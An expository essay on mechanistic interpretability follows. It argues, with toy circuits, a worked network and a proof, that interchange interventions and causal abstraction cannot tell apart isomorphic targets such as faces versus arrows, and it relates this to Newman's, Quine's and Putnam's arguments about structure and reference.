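# Why interchange interventions and causal abstraction cannot alone select among isomorphic targets

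## What do interchange interventions and causal abstraction show about a network?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by finding the computation inside it. Anyone who has the weights can read and overwrite every number the network produces between input and output, but these numbers explain little by themselves. Since about 2020, researchers have relied on a particular kind of experiment to get from the numbers to an explanation. They run the network on one input, replace part of its internal state with the state it had on another input, and check whether the output changes as a simple hypothesis about the computation predicts. The replacement step is called an interchange intervention or activation patching. Causal abstraction, the theory behind it, defines when a simple model correctly describes how a complicated system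 works.

If such an experiment succeeds completely, a researcher knows which internal state drives an answer, but not necessarily what the state is about. This is easy to miss because people tend to name a state after its subject matter as soon as they have found what it does. For example, they call a state that drives judgments about whether two faces match "the same-expression variable", a name that already assumes the state is about facial expressions.

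Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state or set of states that represents something, from its target, which is the thing or domain in the world that it represents. The distinction matters most when two possible targets are isomorphic, which means that a one-to-one mapping between them preserves all the relations under consideration. For example, faces that smile or frown and arrows that point up or down are isomorphic if sameness is the only relation considered. If smiling is mapped to up and frowning to down, two faces have the same expression exactly when the corresponding arrows point the same way.

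### A circuit for comparing pairs

The usual worked example is a task from comparative psychology. A subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether they show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or both differ. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, while pigeons and several other species have not shown that they can. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) write the obvious solution as a causal model, which is a set of variables, each with possible values and a rule that computes its value from other variables.

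Their model has four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1. In the story that goes with it, A1 and A2 stand for two shapes, and A3 and A4 for the expressions on two faces. The remaining variables follow three rules:

- B1 is 1 if A1 equals A2, and 0 otherwise ("the first pair is the same").
- B2 is 1 if A3 equals A4, and 0 otherwise ("the second pair is the same").
- C is 1 if B1 equals B2, and 0 otherwise. This is the answer.

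On the input (1, 1, 0, 1) the first pair matches and the second does not, so B1 = 1, B2 = 0 and C = 0.

An intervention holds a variable at a fixed value, overriding the rule that normally sets it, and leaves every other rule unchanged. In an interchange intervention, the fixed value comes from a second run of the same system. The experimenter records the variable's value on a source input, then forces that value into the run on a base input. Suppose the base is (1, 1, 0, 1) and the source is (0, 1, 0, 1). On the source, B1 = 0. Setting B1 to 0 in the base run makes it agree with B2, which is also 0, so C flips from 0 to 1. The first two inputs are still equal in the patched run, but this no longer affects C, because C depends on them only through B1.

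This source has the same second pair as the base, so the patched run has exactly the B-values of the source run, and a sceptic could say that the experiment merely swapped one whole run for another. Using the source (0, 1, 1, 1) avoids this objection. It has B1 = 0 and B2 = 1, so it gives C = 0, as does the base. When the source's B1 is put into the base, C becomes 1, an output that neither input produces alone.

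### The same test on a small network

The experiment reveals nothing new about the circuit, whose rules are known in advance. It is useful for a system whose organisation is in doubt, so Geiger, Harding and Icard build a small neural network by hand and show that the circuit describes it. The network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output y. Every unit after the inputs takes a weighted sum of the layer before it and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

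The first hidden layer computes four one-sided differences: x1 − x2, x2 − x1, x3 − x4 and x4 − x3, each cut off at zero. If the first pair matches, the first two units are both 0. If it does not, one of them is positive. Write p for the sum of the first two units and q for the sum of the last two. On ordinary inputs p is then the size of the difference within the first pair, and q the size of the difference within the second. The second hidden layer holds p − q and q − p (again cut off at zero), p, and q. The output adds the first two of these and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

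y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q)

The network's answer counts as "yes" (C = 1) if y is 0 and "no" (C = 0) if y is above 0. The two sources from the circuit example give the following runs.

| Run | Inputs | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | y | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| First source | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
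| Second source | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Base, with the first two hidden units from either source | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

The patched network changes its output from 0 to 1, as the circuit does.

Some text versions of the paper show the last two output weights as 0.99 instead of −0.99. With positive weights the example fails, because the patched run gives y = 1.98 and hence C = 0, where the circuit requires 1. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) supports the minus signs, since its output formula for a larger version of the same network subtracts both terms. The subtraction is needed for richer inputs, where two pairs can differ by unequal amounts. Both pairs then count as "different" although p and q are not equal, so |p − q| alone would give the wrong answer.

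To compare the network with the circuit, someone has to specify an alignment map, a function that translates states of the network into values of the simpler model's variables. The map defines which parts of the network correspond to each variable and how to read a value off them. In this example, each input corresponds to its own variable. B1 corresponds to the first two hidden units, and the map assigns it 1 if they are equal and 0 if they are not. B2 corresponds to the other two hidden units in the same way. The second hidden layer corresponds to no variable, because the circuit leaves out that level of detail. The map also merges the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), translating both into B1 = 0, because the circuit doesn't use the direction of a difference.

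With an alignment map in hand, the central definition is short. Write L for the network and H for the simpler model, τ for the map that translates states, and ω for the matching translation of interventions on L into interventions on H. Then H is a constructive abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that has a translation,

τ(Run(L under i)) = Run(H under ω(i)).

We can get a circuit state from an intervention on the network by intervening, letting the network run, and translating the result, or by translating the intervention first and then letting the circuit run. The definition requires both methods to always produce the same circuit state. This report uses the broader term causal abstraction to include cases where the translation is more elaborate than sorting units into groups.

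Real networks seldom satisfy an all-or-nothing definition, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of interchange interventions on which the network's output matches the simpler model's prediction. The toy network has 16 possible inputs, which gives 256 combinations of base and source for B1 and another 256 for B2. The output matches the prediction on all 512, so the accuracy is 100%. Only 32 of these interventions amount to a check of ordinary behaviour, because their base and source are the same.

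A wrong guess about the vehicle lowers the score. Suppose a researcher aligned B1 with the first hidden unit alone. That unit is 1 when the first pair is (1, 0), but 0 when the pair is (0, 1) or when its two values match. Patching the unit from the source (0, 1, 0, 1) into the base therefore changes nothing, and y stays at 0.01 where the circuit predicts a flip. Over all 256 combinations, this swap produces the predicted output 176 times, about 69%. Middling scores need careful interpretation, because this unit carries only half of the variable and still does much better than a coin toss.

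### Why trained networks usually need a rotation

A person building a network by hand can give each variable its own units. Gradient descent does not enforce this separation, and since the 1980s connectionist researchers have found that trained networks spread information over many units, with each unit serving several functions. Sorting the units of such a network into groups fails to isolate the variables, even if the network does compute them.

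Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network of two hidden units that computes the logical "and" of two bits. Its first layer rotates the input by 20 degrees:

h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2

h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

The network outputs "true" if h1 + h2 is above 1.8, which happens only for the input (1, 1). If h1 carries the first bit, then patching h1 from the source input (1, 1) into the base input (0, 1) should turn the first bit from 0 into 1 and the output from false into true. But the sum after patching is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays false. A researcher who stopped here would conclude that the network has no separate state for the first bit.

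She would be wrong. Rotating the pair (h1, h2) back by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates that are exactly x1 and x2. Exchanging the first coordinate, rotating forward again, and letting the network continue now gives a sum of 1.88 and an output of true. The first test failed on this same network because the experimenter had divided the state along the wrong axes.

In this toy case the right angle is known. For a trained network it has to be found, and the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues propose for finding it, distributed alignment search, goes as follows:

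1. Choose a layer, and decide how many dimensions each variable of the simpler model may occupy.
2. Start with some rotation of the layer's activation space. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), a paper that applies the method to counting tasks, this is simply z = Qh, where h is the activation vector and Q the rotation matrix.
3. Draw a base and a source input. Rotate both activation vectors, copy the dimensions reserved for one variable from the source to the base, rotate back, and let the network finish its run.
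4. Compare the output with what the simpler model gives under the same exchange, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. After many repetitions, measure interchange intervention accuracy on pairs of inputs that played no part in the search.

Some dimensions are usually left over. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes them as a separate subspace, unchanged by the exchange, for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. The rotation becomes part of the alignment map, and a variable is carried by a set of directions in activation space rather than by a group of neurons. Each direction may involve every neuron in the layer.

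Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a plain feed-forward network to compare pairs until it solved the task perfectly, then found a rotation under which the two-step circuit scored 100%. They found no groups of individual neurons that did as well. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with a three-layer network that takes four objects, each a vector of four numbers, and answers more than 99% of ordinary inputs correctly. Aligning variables with single neurons generally gave the lowest scores. Rotations scored much higher in the early layers, but their scores dropped markedly in the third.

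The same rerun included a rival hypothesis, that the network copies the first object into an internal variable and works out the answer from there in one step. Its score stayed around 50%, which on a yes-or-no task is what guessing achieves. So the test can turn a hypothesis down, at least while the alignment map is something as modest as a rotation. (With no limit on the map it loses this power, since Sutter and colleagues prove that under fairly weak assumptions any algorithm then fits any network.)

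### What a perfect score establishes

Before intervention methods became common, researchers usually looked for a variable in a network by training a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict the variable from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024) illustrate this in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* with the example of someone who throws block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with the word. Experimenters can test whether a network uses a state by replacing it with a state from another run. If the answer changes as predicted, later processing depends on that state.

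A perfect score for every variable shows much more than one such dependence. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a paper on whether interpretability methods lead to a single explanation, describes the ideal case as one in which every possible intervention has the same effect in the network and in the simpler model. For the equality circuit, this means that the network has one state corresponding to B1 and another corresponding to B2, that an experimenter can exchange either without disturbing the other, and that the answer then depends on the two as the circuit specifies. This is knowledge of how the network works, and an experimenter can use it to control the network, for example by making it treat a matching pair as a mismatch.

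The claim holds relative to the alignment map used. It covers only the values that actual inputs produce, because an interchange intervention can only insert a state that occurred in another run. In any network of realistic size, the evidence for it also comes from a sample of input pairs.

A perfect score also does not rule out that the network stores the variable in a more roundabout form. Geiger, Wu and colleagues found this in a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. A variable for "the first word entails the second" (as "dog" entails "mammal") scored 100%, but the states carrying it split into two parts, one for the identity of each word. The model had stored the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them. The states they found in the equality network did not split in this way. It took a further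 experiment to distinguish the two cases, because both had perfect scores.

So far the finding concerns vehicles and their causal roles, not their targets. The score is computed from activations, a map from activations to the values 0 and 1, and a count of how often two outputs agree. The faces themselves are not used. Geiger, Harding and Icard bring in the faces by openly assuming that the inputs and outputs already have meaning, and they set aside the question of how that meaning arose. Given that assumption, they argue, an intermediate state takes its content from its place in the circuit. B2 represents "these two faces have the same expression" because it carries information about whether they do, because the system uses that information to reach its answer, and because it can be wrong. If both faces smile and an experimenter forces B2 to 0, B2 misrepresents the pair and the answer is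 also wrong.

This is a plausible account of how B2 gets its meaning from A3 and A4, but it still assumes what A3 and A4 mean. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a child who applies the same circuit to arrows that point up or down. If 1 stands for "up" instead of "smiling" and 0 for "down" instead of "frowning", every number in the table of runs stays the same, but B2 now carries information about arrows, the system uses that information, and forcing B2 to 0 when both arrows point up produces an error about arrows.

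## Why does relabeling the world leave every test result unchanged?

Replacing the faces with arrows does not change the table of runs, because two maps connect an activation to a smiling face and an experimenter needs only one of them to compute a score.

The first is the alignment map τ, which takes, for example, the activations (0, 1) of the last two units in the first hidden layer to B2 = 0. The second is the interpretation map ρ, which assigns items in the world to such values, for example "smiling" to A3 = 1 and "the two expressions differ" to B2 = 0. Anyone who claims that the two hidden units represent a difference in expression relies on both maps, using τ to get from the activations to B2 = 0 and ρ to get from B2 = 0 to a fact about faces.

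Interchange intervention accuracy depends on τ, so a mistake in τ can lower the score, as aligning B1 with a single hidden unit did. A mistake in ρ has no effect on the score, because ρ does not appear in the definition that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give.

In practice, researchers also build τ without referring to the world. They choose which units go with which variable and how to read the inputs, then assign each hidden state the value that the simpler model computes for that variable on the input that produced the state. So they get B2's values by running the circuit on input codes, without needing to look at a face.

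Notation can make arbitrary labels look like part of the model. For example, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues write one version of the equality task with a triangle, a square and a pentagon as the possible values of each input. The model's rules depend only on whether two values are identical, so any three distinct symbols would work equally well. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) is more explicit. It uses separate sets of variables for the factors that generated the data and the concepts in the simpler model, and it does not assume that the two coincide.

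Causal models connect to physical reality through interventions. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) explain in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* that an intervention in a model should correspond to something a person could do, at least hypothetically. If a variable records whether a light bulb is on, setting it to 0 corresponds to flipping the switch or removing the bulb. Here the person acts on the same object that the variable describes. In a neural network, the two objects are different. To set B2 to 0, an experimenter overwrites two activations and leaves every face unchanged, so the correspondence connects B2 only to its vehicle, those two activations.

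If ρ plays no part in the score, changing ρ doesn't change the score. But many researchers treat a model's values as meaningful from the start, so "smiling" is itself the value, and a model about arrows is a new hypothesis that needs its own test. The invariance also holds on that view, but showing this requires a proof.

### The proof

Suppose a researcher replaces the model H by a new model H′ with the same variables and new values. For each variable X, let σ_X be a bijection from the old values to the new ones, which means that every new value comes from exactly one old value. Write σ for all these bijections applied together. Three things have to change along with the values:

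- **The rules.** To compute a variable in H′, undo the relabeling of the values it depends on, apply the old rule, and relabel the result. In symbols, F′_X = σ_X ∘ F_X ∘ σ⁻¹, where ∘ means that the function on the right acts first.
- **The interventions.** If a network intervention used to correspond to setting X to x, it now corresponds to setting X to σ_X(x). The new translation of interventions is ω′.
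- **The alignment map.** Read the network as before, then relabel: τ′ = σ ∘ τ.

The network L, its inputs and the list of interventions on it stay as they were.

The first step is to show, one variable at a time in causal order from inputs to output, that every run of H′ is a relabeled run of H. If an input, or any other variable X that the experimenter fixes, has the value x in H, it has the value σ_X(x) in H′ by construction. Every other variable X depends only on earlier variables, which have already been shown to have their relabeled values. The new rule for X undoes that relabeling, applies the old rule to get the old value of X, and relabels the result, so X has its relabeled value too. This also covers interchange interventions, because the value that a variable takes on a source input in H′ is the relabeled version of the value it takes in H.

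The second step compares the new model with the network. For every intervention i on L,

τ′(Run(L under i)) = σ(τ(Run(L under i)))

Run(H′ under ω′(i)) = σ(Run(H under ω(i))).

A bijection never sends two different values to the same value, so the two right-hand sides are equal exactly when τ(Run(L under i)) equals Run(H under ω(i)), which is the condition the old model had to meet. The same holds if we compare only the output variable. Every intervention therefore gives the same result, match or mismatch, when tested against H′ as it did against H.

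Accuracy is an average of these matches and misses, so it is identical for the two models. The argument doesn't assume that H describes the network well. Relabeling leaves the score unchanged whether H scores 69% or is useless and scores 50%.

For example, let σ swap 0 and 1 for B1 and leave the other variables alone, so that B1 = 1 now means A1 and A2 differ. The two rules that involve B1 become "B1 is 1 if A1 does not equal A2" and "C is 1 if B1 does not equal B2". The new alignment map assigns B1 the value 1 if the first two hidden units are unequal. Take the base (1, 1, 0, 1) and the source (0, 1, 1, 1) from the earlier example. The source now gives B1 = 1 instead of 0. Putting this value into the base run, where B2 = 0, gives C = 1. The old circuit also gave C = 1, and the patched network still has y = 0, which counts as C = 1.

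The proof also applies to distributed alignment search. If the experimenter relabels the predictions and the reading of the outputs together, the mismatch that the search minimizes stays the same on every pair of inputs. Gradient descent from the same starting rotation then follows the same path to the same directions in activation space.

### What the theory already contains

Two published results about exact transformations lead to the same conclusion for perfect scores. One causal model is an exact transformation of another when translating states and interventions from one to the other never changes a prediction. Causal abstraction in the narrow sense, with a separate group of units for each variable, is a special case. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that rewriting a model through a bijection gives an exact transformation of it, and Geiger, Harding and Icard build their account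 of computation on this theorem. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that exact transformations compose, so if H is an exact transformation of the network and H′ is an exact transformation of H, then H′ is also an exact transformation of the network. The direct proof also covers the imperfect scores that researchers obtain in practice.

Rubenstein and colleagues also show that renaming variables is an exact transformation, as when the first pair's variable is called B2 and the second pair's B1. They treat this as a sanity check, since it would be problematic if the labelling mattered. Their lemma covers the names of variables and not their values, but the motive is the same for both. A theory would be defective if a hypothesis's score depended on whether it was written with 0 and 1 or with "false" and "true". The invariance is therefore part of the design, and a better definition of abstraction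 should not remove it.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues also allow graded measures based on a distance between predicted and actual values, such as the absolute difference between two sums, and relabeling can change these scores. If the model predicts 3 and the network gives 4, the error is 1. Exchanging the labels 4 and 9 raises the error to 6, unless the experimenter carries the old distances over to the new labels. If the measure stays the same, only relabelings that preserve distances, such as adding 10 to every value, leave every score unchanged. This fits the definition of an isomorphism, since distance is now one of the relations it must preserve.

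### Redescriptions that do change the result

A redescription that merges values can fail as a causal abstraction, as Rubenstein and colleagues illustrate with cholesterol. Physicians once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but studies of diets that raised it gave contradictory results. The total is the sum of two kinds of cholesterol with opposite effects on the heart, so two diets can raise it equally and have opposite consequences. A model that contains only the total cannot predict both. A bijection avoids this problem because it preserves every distinction between the old values.

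A one-to-one relabeling can still change test results if it mixes several variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit for the equality task. Its variable D1 is 1 if the first pair matches, like B1. D2 is 1 if the two pairs show the same relation, and the circuit computes it from all four inputs at once. The output C is a copy of D2. B1 equals D1, and B2 is 1 exactly when D1 equals D2, which gives a bijection between the four combinations of D-values and the four combinations of B-values.

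An experimenter can still tell the circuits apart. Changing B1 alone in the first circuit flips the answer, while changing D1 alone in the second has no effect, since C depends only on D2. To imitate "set B1 to 0" in the second circuit, she must hold D1 at 0 and also give D2 a new rule that makes it 1 exactly when A3 and A4 differ. The circuits are exact transformations of each other only if such compound operations count as interventions.

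Zaghw and colleagues consider a learned representation whose coordinates fall into blocks, one for each concept in a simpler model. They show that a bijection is guaranteed to preserve every abstraction of this form exactly when it acts separately within each block, optionally followed by moving coordinates to new positions, provided that the researcher keeps track of where each block went. Any other bijection may preserve a particular abstraction, but it breaks at least one other. Their counterexample replaces two binary variables (x1, x2) with (x1 xor x2, x2), where "xor" is 1 if its arguments differ. In the new variables, the operation "set x1 to 0" becomes "copy the second variable into the first", which no longer sets anything to a fixed value.

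Their theorem concerns changes to the lower-level representation, whereas σ changes the simpler model. It still applies if we treat the circuit as the lower-level representation, with one variable per block. This is why the proof above relabels each variable separately. The relabeled model then has the same variables in the same causal order, aligned with the same parts of the network, and ordinary interchange interventions cannot distinguish it from the original.

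### Smiles, frowns and arrows

Some relabelings of the equality circuit are even simpler because they leave every rule unchanged. One example exchanges 0 and 1 in both A3 and A4. The rewritten rule for B2 undoes the exchange on both inputs and then checks whether they are equal. Two values are equal exactly when their exchanged versions are, so this is the same as the old rule, and H′ is the same model as H.

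The circuit describes the faces just as well if 1 stands for frowning and 0 for smiling, because B2 is still 1 exactly when the expressions match. Swapping smiling and frowning is an automorphism, an isomorphism from a domain to itself. The same swap works for the shapes in the first pair, say diamonds and squares. Each pair can keep or swap its code, which gives four labelings, including the original. With three shapes per input, as in the version by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, each pair has six permissible codes, so the two pairs together have 36.

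Switching to arrows changes the domain as well, so nothing in the new interpretation is about faces. The table below applies several interpretations to the circuit's base run, which has inputs 1, 1, 0, 1. Under every interpretation, B1 = 1, B2 = 0 and C = 0.

| Interpretation | First pair (1, 1) | Second pair (0, 1) | B1 = 1 | B2 = 0 | C = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | two diamonds | frowning, smiling | shapes match | expressions differ | the pairs show different relations |
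| Smiling and frowning exchanged | two diamonds | smiling, frowning | shapes match | expressions differ | the pairs show different relations |
| Arrows in place of faces | two diamonds | down, up | shapes match | directions differ | the pairs show different relations |
| Code exchanged in A1 and A3 only | square, diamond | smiling, smiling | shapes differ | expressions match | the pairs show different relations |

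The last row shows that interchange interventions cannot even establish that B2 represents sameness in general, which is what the face and arrow interpretations have in common. Suppose the two positions in a pair use opposite codes, so that 1 means a square in the first position and a diamond in the second. Then B1 is 1 when the shapes differ and 0 when they match. If the second pair works the same way, B2 is reversed too. C compares the two reversed variables and still gives the right answer about the relation between the pairs. This interpretation is awkward, and a researcher who knows how the inputs encode shapes can rule it out. But the interchange interventions give her no reason to, so even the difference between "same" and "different" depends on an assumption about the inputs.

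Geiger, Harding and Icard instead use the arrows as new stimuli. If the child who solved the task with faces fails with arrows, they conclude that B2 represented sameness only within a limited domain. This experiment is informative because it tests whether the arrows reach the same circuit. A relabeling adds no stimuli and only redescribes runs the experimenter has already recorded.

Some interpretations describe the world better than others. Consider a circuit that outputs 1 when A3 and A4 are both 1, and suppose that its output means "both faces smile". If we exchange smiling and frowning in the inputs but keep the meaning of the output, the circuit is wrong about two of the four possible pairs. It answers "yes" to two frowning faces and "no" to two smiling ones. Its interchange intervention accuracy does not change, because the score never depended on the faces. Someone who compares the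 answers with the faces will notice the errors and can reject the interpretation. The same comparison reveals no errors in the equality circuit, because there the exchange is an isomorphism that preserves equality, the only relation the circuit uses.

### Is the difference only notation?

A critic could reply that the relabeled targets differ only in notation. A table's length can be given in inches or in centimetres, and nobody concludes from this that a tape measure leaves the length undetermined. Some published work supports this reply. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe a model and its bijective translation as two equivalent descriptions of one causal setup. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, go further and define an interpretation of a network without specifying the values of its variables. They count two interpretations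 as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Sun and Toneva turn this criterion into a method that compares the internal representations of networks without first describing their algorithms. They tried it on 600 small transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four of the six underlying algorithms sort the list, and two count its elements. The average similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and the counting ones, so the criterion detects real differences between algorithms. But if the permitted alignments include the relabeled ones, H and H′ count as one interpretation under the same criterion, because anyone who can align a network with H can align it with H′ by adding σ.

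The critic is right about H and H′. To see whether she is also right about faces and arrows, we have to follow the complete path from activation to world, which is ρ ∘ τ. Suppose a researcher renames the values of B1, as in the small case above, so that 0 and 1 trade places. If she is careful she also updates the key that says what the values stand for, and writes down that 0 now means "the shapes match". Her new interpretation map is ρ′ = ρ ∘ σ⁻¹. For any network state s,

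ρ′(τ′(s)) = ρ(σ⁻¹(σ(τ(s)))) = ρ(τ(s)).

The two relabelings cancel, and every activation pattern stands for the same fact as before. This is the change from inches to centimetres.

Replacing faces with arrows is a different operation because it keeps the values, the rules and τ the same and applies a function f from faces to arrows after the old interpretation map ρ. The complete path is now f(ρ(τ(s))), and nothing cancels f, so the activation that stood for a smiling face now stands for an arrow pointing up. This is like keeping the tape measure's reading of "80 centimetres" but taking it as the width of the door instead of the table.

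The claims about faces and arrows are different claims rather than two notations for one, because one can be true while the other is false. In a room with two smiling faces on one wall and an up arrow next to a down arrow on the opposite wall, a B2 value of 1 is correct as a representation of the faces but incorrect as a representation of the arrows. A full record of the activations and of every interchange intervention does not determine whether B2 is correct or incorrect in this room.

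Exchanging smiling and frowning changes what A3 and A4 stand for, since a value of 1 now represents a frowning face, but B2 stands for matching expressions on both interpretations. An ambiguity in the inputs therefore need not affect every later variable. The interpretation with arrows and the one with opposite codes do change what B2 stands for.

The critic can't conclude that there is no fact about whether the network represents faces or arrows just because no interchange intervention separates them. Interchange interventions are not the only relevant evidence. There is also a fact about whether the inputs came from a camera pointed at faces or at arrows, though it still has to be argued that this fact determines what the network represents. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised the corresponding problem for language by permuting the objects that words refer to.

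She can also hold that B2 represents only the structure that the possible targets share. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention a view of this kind, conceptual role semantics, without committing to it. On that view, an internal state's role in the system may be all there is to its content. This is consistent with the proof, but anyone who adopts it has to stop calling B2 "the same-expression variable", because that name picks out one of the isomorphic targets.

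## What did earlier arguments about structure and reference establish?

Philosophers asked whether knowing a structure is enough to know what has that structure long before activation patching existed. They asked this first about physics, then about language, and later about computers. Their arguments hold different things fixed, so they do not all apply to neural networks in the same way.

### Newman's objection to Russell

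In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the parts of the physical world that we do not perceive. Someone who hears two notes of different pitch can infer that their causes differ in some property that corresponds to pitch, but not what that property is like in itself.

The mathematician Max Newman replied a year later in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman, 1928), which first defines sameness of structure, or isomorphism. For example, we can map a group of people by drawing a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two who are acquainted. The map then has the same structure as the group, though the dots and the people need nothing else in common.

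Newman describes four people, A, B, C and D. A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, while the other two pairs are strangers, so acquaintance arranges them in a cycle. Any four objects, such as a kettle, a lamp, a spoon and a coin, also form a cycle under some relation. We can define a relation R that links the kettle to the lamp, the lamp to the spoon, the spoon to the coin and the coin to the kettle, and links no other pairs. We only need to count the objects to know that such a relation exists.

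The same method works for any structure and any collection with the right number of members. So if we know nothing about R except that it exists, the claim "there is a relation R that gives the world structure W" conveys only how many things the world contains. The claim about the four people is different because it concerns acquaintance, which is what Newman calls "a given, definite, relation", and acquaintance might not have formed a cycle among them.

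Newman rejects as too weak the objection that the relation between the kettle and the lamp is only a list of pairs and not a real relation. Suppose four objects are named a, α, β and γ, and someone wants a relation that links a to each of the others but links none of the others to each other. "Has a name from a different alphabet" is a real relation that does this. It seems trivial, but anyone who wants to exclude it has to separate important relations from trivial ones, and Newman sees no basis for doing so if all we know about a relation is which objects it links.

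He concludes that Russell must allow direct knowledge of at least one relation between unperceived events, and suggests causal proximity, meaning that two events happen near each other or overlap. Russell conceded the point in a letter, which Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, quote at length. He wrote that he had always assumed a continuity in space and time between what we perceive and the rest of the world. (Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that a crucial "not" is missing from the printed letter, so its details are open to dispute.)

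Demopoulos and Friedman also separate Newman's problem from the problem of choosing a domain. A geometry can describe points in physical space or sets of real numbers. Russell could set the numbers aside because only the spatial interpretation connects with observation. Newman's problem remains after we choose the domain, because we still have to say which relation on it the theory is about. Both problems arise for the equality circuit. Choosing between faces and arrows means choosing a domain, while exchanging smiling and frowning leaves the domain unchanged.

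Newman's objection also applies to theories of representation. Suppose an internal structure represents a domain whenever some relation on the domain has the same structure. The blog post *Structural Representation Again* (2013) points out that only the number of elements in the domain would then matter, and treats this conclusion as incredible.

In *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, Isaac (2019) replies that this charge of triviality misapplies the mathematics. Whether two domains are isomorphic is undefined until someone specifies which relations have to match. The natural numbers and the fractions match one to one as bare sets but not as orderings, because there is always another fraction between any two different fractions, while there is no whole number between 2 and 3. So once we have named the relations, a claim of isomorphism can be false.

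Isaac's reply works against relations that someone invents after the fact to fit the structure. It doesn't help with faces and arrows, because "has the same expression" and "points the same way" are both ordinary relations that a researcher could have named in advance, and both match the circuit.

### Moving the objects around

Newman looks for a new relation among a fixed set of objects. Later arguments change which objects the names refer to, and adjust what the predicates apply to so that the same sentences stay true. Button and Walsh (2016), in *Structure and Categoricity*, call the underlying method the push-through construction. It starts from an interpretation of a language, which assigns an object to each name and a set of objects, or of pairs of objects, to each predicate. It then uses a one-to-one mapping to replace every object in these assignments.

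Suppose a world has three objects: a dog named Rex, a cat named Tom, and a cherry. The only chasing in this world is Rex chasing Tom. A mapping π sends Rex to Tom, Tom to the cherry, and the cherry to Rex.

| Expression | Original interpretation | After pushing through π |
|---|---|---|
| "Rex" | Rex | Tom |
| "is a cat" | Tom | the cherry |
| "chases" | Rex to Tom | Tom to the cherry |

The sentence "Rex chases a cat" is true on the original interpretation because Rex chases Tom and Tom is a cat. It is also true on the new one, where "Rex" names Tom, "chases" stands for a relation that holds from Tom to the cherry, and "is a cat" applies to the cherry. "Rex is a cat" and "Some cat chases Rex" are false on both interpretations.

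The same holds for every other sentence built from these words. A predicate applies to an object under the new interpretation exactly when it applied, under the old one, to the object that π maps to it. Words such as "some" and "every" still range over all three objects. We constructed the rules of the relabeled causal model in the same way.

Demopoulos and Friedman describe Rudolf Carnap's attempt in 1928 to define every scientific concept by structure alone, starting from a single basic relation of remembered similarity between experiences. Carnap already saw that a one-to-one transformation of the basic elements produces new relations with exactly the same structure. He therefore required the basic relation to be "founded", roughly meaning that it corresponds to something natural that a person can experience, and he proposed to treat foundedness as a concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman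 reject that proposal because nothing in pure logic separates natural relations from arbitrary ones.

W. V. Quine turned the construction into an argument about reference in the 1960s. He called a one-to-one mapping of this kind a proxy function. One of his examples maps every physical object to its cosmic complement, the whole universe minus that object. "Fido" then names Fido's complement, and "is a dog" applies to the complements of dogs, so "Fido is a dog" is true in exactly the same circumstances as before.

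Quine stressed that the evidence for whole sentences also stays the same. A speaker who sees a rabbit will agree to "there's a rabbit" whether we take her word "rabbit" to apply to rabbits or to their complements. He concluded that we can sensibly ask what a word refers to only relative to some way of translating it into a language we already use. Johnson (2002), in *Structural Semantics*, applies Quine's arguments to mental states. She defends a theory on which a mental state represents something when a mapping from one to the other preserves structure. Such a mapping always exists for more than one external system, which she calls the uniqueness problem.

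Hilary Putnam's permutation argument uses the same construction. If there are as many cats as cherries, we can choose a permutation of all the objects in the world that sends every cat to a cherry. If we reinterpret the other words to match, every sentence keeps its truth value, although "cat" now refers to cherries. Putnam considered this result absurd and, according to PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument*, intended it to refute metaphysical realism, the view that even an ideal scientific theory could be false.

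Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, reaches a similar result even after fixing how "red", "touches" and other observational words apply to things that people can observe. Many interpretations preserve those applications and make an ideal scientific theory true, but assign different referents to the theory's other terms. He argues that facts about what we would observe under other circumstances don't remove these differences, because statements about what would happen also need an interpretation.

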